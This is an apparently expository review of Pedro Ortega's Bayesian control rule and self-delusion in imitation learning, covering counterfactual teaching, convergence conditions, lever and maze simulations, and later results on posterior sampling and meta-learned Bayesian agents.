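Their only experiment uses five levers. The best one pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Two agents that don't know the best lever use an exact model of this process to imitate the expert for twenty rounds. One conditions on its past actions and the other intervenes on them. The first agent settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the second found the best lever in all three.

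This follows from the given probabilities. Each time the conditioning agent pulls a lever, it multiplies the odds that this lever is the best by six, because the expert favours the best lever by that factor. A failure to pay should divide the odds by three, so an unrewarded pull still doubles them. In one run, the agent pulled a bad lever nineteen times out of twenty and collected five rewards.

The six short runs are only an illustration, and they don't quite fit the description. Neither agent should choose a lever with a probability above 0.6, yet one run contains eighteen identical choices in a row, which would happen in at most about one in 10,000 runs. The published runs probably come from somewhat different settings. The argument for the delusion is based on the calculation, which doesn't depend on these runs.

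In a language model, the hidden variable is what the writer knew or intended but left out of the text. For example, people who state what is on a menu have usually seen it. If a model generates such a statement and then treats it like any other text, it will continue as if somebody had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. They don't measure the effect in a real language model. They also warn that training a model on its own earlier output will reinforce the same mistakes.

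A related shortcut has the same flaw. A designer can train a model on recordings labelled with their final score, then have it generate the actions that go with a high score. The model treats that score as evidence about the hidden circumstances, even though the designer chose it, and so acts as if it were in circumstances where high scores are common.

### Asking the expert again

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose changes how the model trains. It interacts with many tasks while an expert who knows the hidden facts looks on. At each step:

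- The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from that prediction. This action goes into the history and affects what happens next.
- The expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The model receives a penalty according to how improbable it thought the expert's action was, and the expert's action is then discarded.
- The environment responds to the model's action, and the model receives a similar penalty for its prediction of the response.

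They call the use of the expert's unexecuted action "counterfactual teaching", and they prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum will treat its past actions as interventions. In the box example, the histories now contain the model's own uninformed choices, half of which lead to the frog, so the model learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

The procedure resembles DAgger, an earlier method in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DAgger addresses small errors that lead the learner into unfamiliar situations, so a learner that copied the expert perfectly would have little need for it. But when the expert has knowledge hidden from the learner, the bias remains no matter how good the learner is or how much data it has.

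The remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is present during training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a task with different hidden facts. More recordings don't help, and Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. A model trained only on web text has the same problem, since the people who wrote the text aren't available to say what they would have written next.

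### Imitation as the foundation

In the 2026 report *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega returns to learning from recordings and makes it the basis of a general theory of agents. As in the thesis, observations change the weights but actions don't, and the agent acts by sampling from the result. In the thesis, a designer chooses a policy for each environment, usually by maximizing a utility, whereas in the report each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole history, including the actions. Reward is one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations and instructions, and the agent may learn to pursue it or to do something else.

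When no designer has matched policies to environments, two programs can predict the same observations but recommend different actions. Since the agent can't learn from its own actions, it can never determine from its own experience which program to follow, so it needs evidence from watching others act.

Ortega has the agent and the world write into a single stream of symbols. At certain places, a random draw determines which of them writes the next action. If the world writes it, the agent sees a demonstration and can learn from it. If the agent writes it, it aims to write what the world would have written. For example, a list of questions and answers might break off after the last question. The earlier answers are demonstrations, and the agent has to supply the missing one.

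The main theorem limits the agent's total error in these places. If the program that generates the world starts with weight $w$, and the odds of the agent having to write are never more than $r$ to 1, then the expected relative entropy between the target and the agent's actions, added up over the whole run, is at most

$$r \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

When each side writes half the time, $r$ is 1 and the bound is the one Hutter proved for prediction. If the agent writes nine times out of ten, the bound is nine times as large, because the agent sees fewer demonstrations for each action it takes. The proof relies on the random draw being independent of what the world would write. The agent's average error is then the same whether or not the world reveals the answer, and when the world does reveal it, the agent is only predicting.

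This is a stronger result about where good behaviour could come from than anything in the thesis, but its conditions are demanding. The agent must not know whose turn it is when it predicts. Ortega explains that otherwise it could learn one pattern for watching and have no evidence about what to do when acting. A chatbot normally doesn't meet this condition, because markers in its text show whose turn it is. The theorem also assumes that the world is a single fixed generator, not a mixture. An expert's private knowledge can be part of such a generator if it never changes, but not if it is drawn afresh for each task, like the location of the prize. The agent comes to match whatever the world would have produced, whether or not that was a good thing to do.

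## Whether the control rule finds the right policy

An agent that follows the Bayesian control rule may start out acting on the wrong modes. The rule is only useful if the observations eventually lead the agent to the policy meant for its actual environment, and Ortega says this doesn't always happen. He proves convergence under two conditions, runs two small simulations and describes a simple case in which the rule does very badly.

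### The convergence theorem

The proof follows a running score for each wrong mode. After each observation, the score changes by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the true mode $\theta^*$ gave to the observation divided by the probability that the wrong mode $\theta$ gave to it:

$$d_t(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ln \frac{P(o_s \mid \theta^*, h_s, a_s)}{P(o_s \mid \theta, h_s, a_s)},$$

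where $h_s$ is the history before step $s$. The weight of the wrong mode is at most $e^{-d_t}$ times its starting odds against the true mode, so if the score grows without limit, the wrong mode drops out.

How fast the score grows depends on what the agent does. If two modes differ only in what they predict for lever B, the score doesn't change while the agent pulls lever A. Since the agent switches between modes, Ortega splits the score into parts, one for each mode whose policy the agent has used. No part falls on average, but random outcomes can lower one temporarily.

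The first condition, bounded variation, limits the effect of chance. For any level of confidence, there must be a fixed number $C$ such that each part stays within $C$ of its average, no matter how long the run is. Chance can then reduce the weight of the true mode only by a limited amount, so the agent draws that mode with at least some fixed probability at every step. The agent therefore keeps returning to the right policy, sometimes for long stretches, and any mode that predicts badly under that policy eventually loses all its weight.

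This leaves the modes that an agent following the right policy could not distinguish from the true one. The second condition, consistency, requires these modes to prescribe the same actions as the true mode in the long run, at which point it doesn't matter which of them the agent draws.

Ortega calls bounded variation "very restrictive" and admits that even simple coin flips fail it. With the two coins from the first section, each toss moves the score up or down by $\ln 3$. If the true coin lands heads three quarters of the time, the average score after 100 tosses is 55, with a standard deviation of about 10. After 10,000 tosses, the average is about 5,500 and the standard deviation about 95. The deviations keep growing, so no fixed $C$ can bound them, even though the wrong coin's weight still goes to zero. Hutter suggested to Ortega that the proof would probably still hold if $C$ could grow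 more slowly than the length of the run, which would allow the proof to cover coin flips.

Consistency also excludes harmless cases. In the earlier example, lever A always gives 0.6 and lever B gives either 1 or 0. If B gives 0, the right policy is to pull A. The condition fails because pulling A never separates the two modes, although they prescribe different levers. But the agent soon draws the wrong mode, pulls B, gets nothing and discards that mode. The real danger is that the agent could switch forever between two modes that prescribe different actions but disagree only about things neither policy would test.

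In the journal version, Ortega and Braun call the two conditions "mild", which is hard to accept. Their proof also covers only a finite number of modes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary set of levers with unknown chances of paying out, which has infinitely many modes, pays out at random like coin flips, and breaks the consistency condition. The simulations have to serve as separate evidence.

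### Levers and a maze

The first simulation used ten levers, each with its own probability of giving a reward of 1, drawn uniformly at the start of a run. The rule is easy to apply here. The agent counts each lever's successes and failures, draws a reward probability for each lever from the distribution those counts imply, and pulls the lever with the highest draw.

Ortega compared this agent with two others over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. One used Gittins indices, which score each lever by its record and by the value of the information another pull might provide. Pulling the lever with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when the levers are independent and rewards are discounted at a constant rate. The other was an ε-greedy agent, which usually pulls the lever with the best record but occasionally pulls one at random.

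In the long run, the control rule did as well as the Gittins indices, but it collected significantly less reward in the early pulls. The indices took several hours to compute beforehand, whereas the control rule needed no preparation. The ε-greedy agent levelled off at pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time.

The ε-greedy agent was a weak baseline, though. Ortega describes its rate of random pulls as decaying from 10%, and the stated settings imply that it shrinks by 1% of its current value with each pull. (The printed formula makes the rate grow instead, apparently because of a misplaced minus sign.) With this decay, the agent makes only about ten random pulls in a whole run, and there are ten levers, so it isn't surprising that it often settled on the wrong one. The comparison with Gittins indices is more informative. There the control rule needed less planning but started more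 slowly, which was the intended tradeoff.

The second simulation was a maze of 7 × 7 squares, in which one move in ten did not go where the agent intended. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.5 and sent the agent to a random square. One-way membranes formed upside-down cups that the agent could enter from any side but leave only at the bottom. Crossing a membrane earned a reward of 1, so an agent could settle into going in and out of a cup and never learn to head for the goal.

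Ortega compared the control rule with R-learning, a method that gradually adjusts its estimates of the average reward and of the value of each action. He tested R-learning at three levels of exploration, with ten runs each. At the end, the control rule averaged a reward of 0.3582 per step, against 0.3056 for R-learning at its best setting. With too little exploration R-learning averaged 0.2049, and with much more it averaged 0.2314. At the two lower exploration settings, R-learning improved faster at first, but the control rule overtook it at around step 125,000 of 500,000.

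The gap at the end is far larger than the variation between runs, so it isn't due to luck. But it comes from one maze and one competing method, with three exploration settings and fixed learning rates, and a better-tuned R-learner might have done better. The two tests show that the rule can find good policies where the theorem doesn't apply, and that a designer can program it without solving the Bellman equations for a mixture of environments. They can't show how well the rule would work in a large environment, or in one where a reward requires a long series of correct actions.

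### Ten identical actions in a row

Ortega gives an example of that last kind. There are two actions, A and B, and two equally likely environments. In one, the agent gets a reward only after choosing A $k$ times in a row, and choosing B at any point sends it back to the start. In the other, the actions swap roles. The agent observes only the reward.

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses A $k$ times and then knows which environment it is in. If the reward has arrived, it is the first environment, and if not, it is the second.

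Under the control rule, the agent draws a new mode at every step. The weights stay equal until a full run has tested one of the environments, so each action is a fair coin flip. Getting $k$ of one particular action in a row takes $2^{k+1}-2$ flips on average, which is 2,046 for $k = 10$. But a run of ten wrong actions with no reward also identifies the environment, and the average wait for a run of either kind is $2^k - 1$, or 1,023 steps, compared with ten for the Bayes-optimal agent.

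The agent correctly weights its beliefs about the two environments throughout, and each mode comes with the correct policy. It still fails because it follows part of one policy and part of the other, and the combination isn't a workable plan.

As a remedy, Ortega suggests that the agent keep the same mode for several steps before drawing again. If it keeps each mode for two steps, the average wait falls from 1,023 steps to 62. At five steps the wait is 15, and at ten the agent matches the Bayes-optimal agent.

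But the designer has to know roughly how long a run is needed, and Ortega points out that in a changing environment there may be no fixed length that works. Suppose the required run at step $t$ is $10\sqrt{t}$ steps. A Bayes-optimal agent that sticks to one action from the start meets the requirement at step 100. An agent that keeps each mode for ten steps would need ten identical draws in a row to do the same, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. After a failed attempt the required run is longer, so most such agents never succeed.

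### One sample per episode

Later work on posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, adopted the remedy. Malcolm Strens had proposed keeping a sampled policy for a whole episode in 2000, before the thesis, but without a performance guarantee.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied one for Markov decision problems that restart after a known number of steps. At the start of each episode, their agent draws one environment from the posterior, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. They measured the agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $\tau$ steps, the expected regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than

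$$\tau S \sqrt{AT},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Four times as many steps only doubles this, so the loss per step keeps shrinking. The bound holds for any starting weights, as an average over the environments weighted by them.

The proof uses the fact that, given what the agent has seen so far, the real environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The best policy's expected reward in the real environment therefore equals the expected reward of the agent's chosen policy in the sampled one. This makes the expected regret the gap between the reward the agent expected from its policy and the reward it actually received. The gap can't persist, because the observations that produce it also correct the posterior.

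Osband and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left with the current brings a small reward and swimming right against it brings a much larger one at the far end. As in the example of identical actions, the agent has to persist in one direction. Over 10,000 steps, split into episodes of 20, the method's total regret was 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, which explores by using optimistic estimates where it has little data. In a test without restarts, the agent drew a new environment whenever the number of times it had tried some action in some state doubled, so the episodes grew longer as it learned. Its regret was 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2.

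*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) shows that the unmodified method achieves the best worst-case regret rate that any method can guarantee. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its expected regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the starting weights. Earlier analyses either proved a weaker bound or needed special assumptions, such as independent beliefs about different parts of the environment.

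The full bound has a second term, of order $S^2AH^2$, which matters when there are few episodes. With ten states, two actions and twenty steps per episode, the bound gives no guarantee for roughly the first 5,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It never gives a useful guarantee for the one-minute agent of the first section, because without assumptions about the environment every history is a separate state.

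### Without states or restarts

For environments with no such structure, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, replaced the episode with an effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all the discounted future value. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, 44 steps contain 99% of the value. Their agent keeps each sampled environment for one horizon, and the share of the value that the horizon must contain rises toward 100% over time.

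Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero if the true environment belongs to a countable class, such as all computable environments. The proof doesn't require bounded variation or consistency, assumptions they call "arguably quite strong". The control rule can even do better than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose lever A always gives 0.6, and lever B has a 10% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. With the same discounting, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries B, because the likely loss outweighs the possible gain. If B is the good lever, that agent loses 0.4 on every pull forever, while an agent that samples modes will eventually try B.

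The theorem gives no rate, however, and the words "still attainable" weaken it considerably, because an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action is equally bad counts as optimal. In the example with the growing run of identical actions, an agent starting again at step 10,000 would need 1,000 identical actions to get the reward. A reward that far away is discounted to practically zero, so the agent satisfies the theorem without ever getting it. To bound the total regret, Leike and colleagues also had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

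Trying everything that might be optimal can also lose a lot of reward. In one of their examples, a safe lever pays slightly less than 1, and one of $n$ other levers pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With 100 other levers, a safe payment of 0.99 and 100 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe lever and earns 1 less than it would by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the best one, and earns about 50 less.

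### The cost of inference

All these results assume that the agent can draw from the exact posterior. Goo and Hong note that this may be difficult, as does Ortega in the thesis. For many models, the posterior has no known formula, and few approximations are fast enough for an agent that has to act between updates. The lever agent only had to keep counts, but the maze agent relied on a simplified model of noise and an approximate sampling method. In a richer environment, inference could use up the computation that the rule saves on planning.

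One reply is to have a neural network learn the inference. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train a network with memory on many environments drawn from the starting distribution. As in counterfactual teaching, the network chooses the actions, and each environment's expert only corrects it. The network is never told which environment it is in, so it does best by mixing the experts' policies as the control rule does. After training, it doesn't need to calculate the posterior explicitly, because its memory carries the relevant information from step to step.

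They illustrate this with a network that predicts tosses of a coin with unknown bias. An exact Bayesian predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far. After training on sequences of ten tosses, the network's memory states formed nearly the same grid as those two counts, and heads then tails led to almost the same state as tails then heads. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and lever tasks. The two behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

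This works well for reducing the computation that inference requires while the agent runs, but it moves that computation to training, where the amount can be very large. Training also has to happen before the agent first acts, which is close to the second fault that Ortega found in expected utility theory, although one round of training serves for every environment in the class. The designer still needs an expert policy for each environment, and has little assurance about environments or sequence lengths outside the training set. Ortega and colleagues also warn that a network trained this way may change its policy at every step, which is the same problem that arose with the identical actions, and they suggest the same remedy of updating the posterior only after a whole episode.

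If training can produce a nearly Bayes-optimal agent, as the results of Mikulik and colleagues suggest, a designer has less reason to accept the control rule's slower learning. Ortega and colleagues also give a training procedure for Bayes-optimal agents, but they consider it far more challenging because no expert can demonstrate the best way to explore, so the network has to discover it from rewards. The control rule still has an advantage where experts are available and exploration is hard to learn.

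### What Ortega thought was missing

Ortega discusses slow convergence and the computational demands of inference alongside the rule. The closing chapter lists other gaps, mostly in the wider theory, starting with the meaning of the conversion factor $\alpha$. Ortega suggests that existing approximations to the ideal agent could fail because $\alpha$ is very large, but asks what $\alpha$ means in practice and how anyone could change it. Without an answer, the suggestion explains very little.

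Ortega also doesn't know whether the theory describes how people make decisions. Experiments by Maurice Allais, Daniel Ellsberg and others had shown that human choices systematically violate expected utility theory, but the thesis doesn't test bounded expected utility or the control rule against those results. Another open question is whether Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, which assumes unlimited resources, could be adapted to agents with limited ones.

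The last gap concerns other agents. In Ortega's setting, the designer starts with a model of how the environment behaves and builds an agent to suit it. In game theory, the designer knows only what the other players want, and their behavior depends on what they expect the agent to do. Ortega leaves open whether an agent uncertain about its own policy is essentially a player in one of John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, where players are unsure of each other's aims and knowledge.
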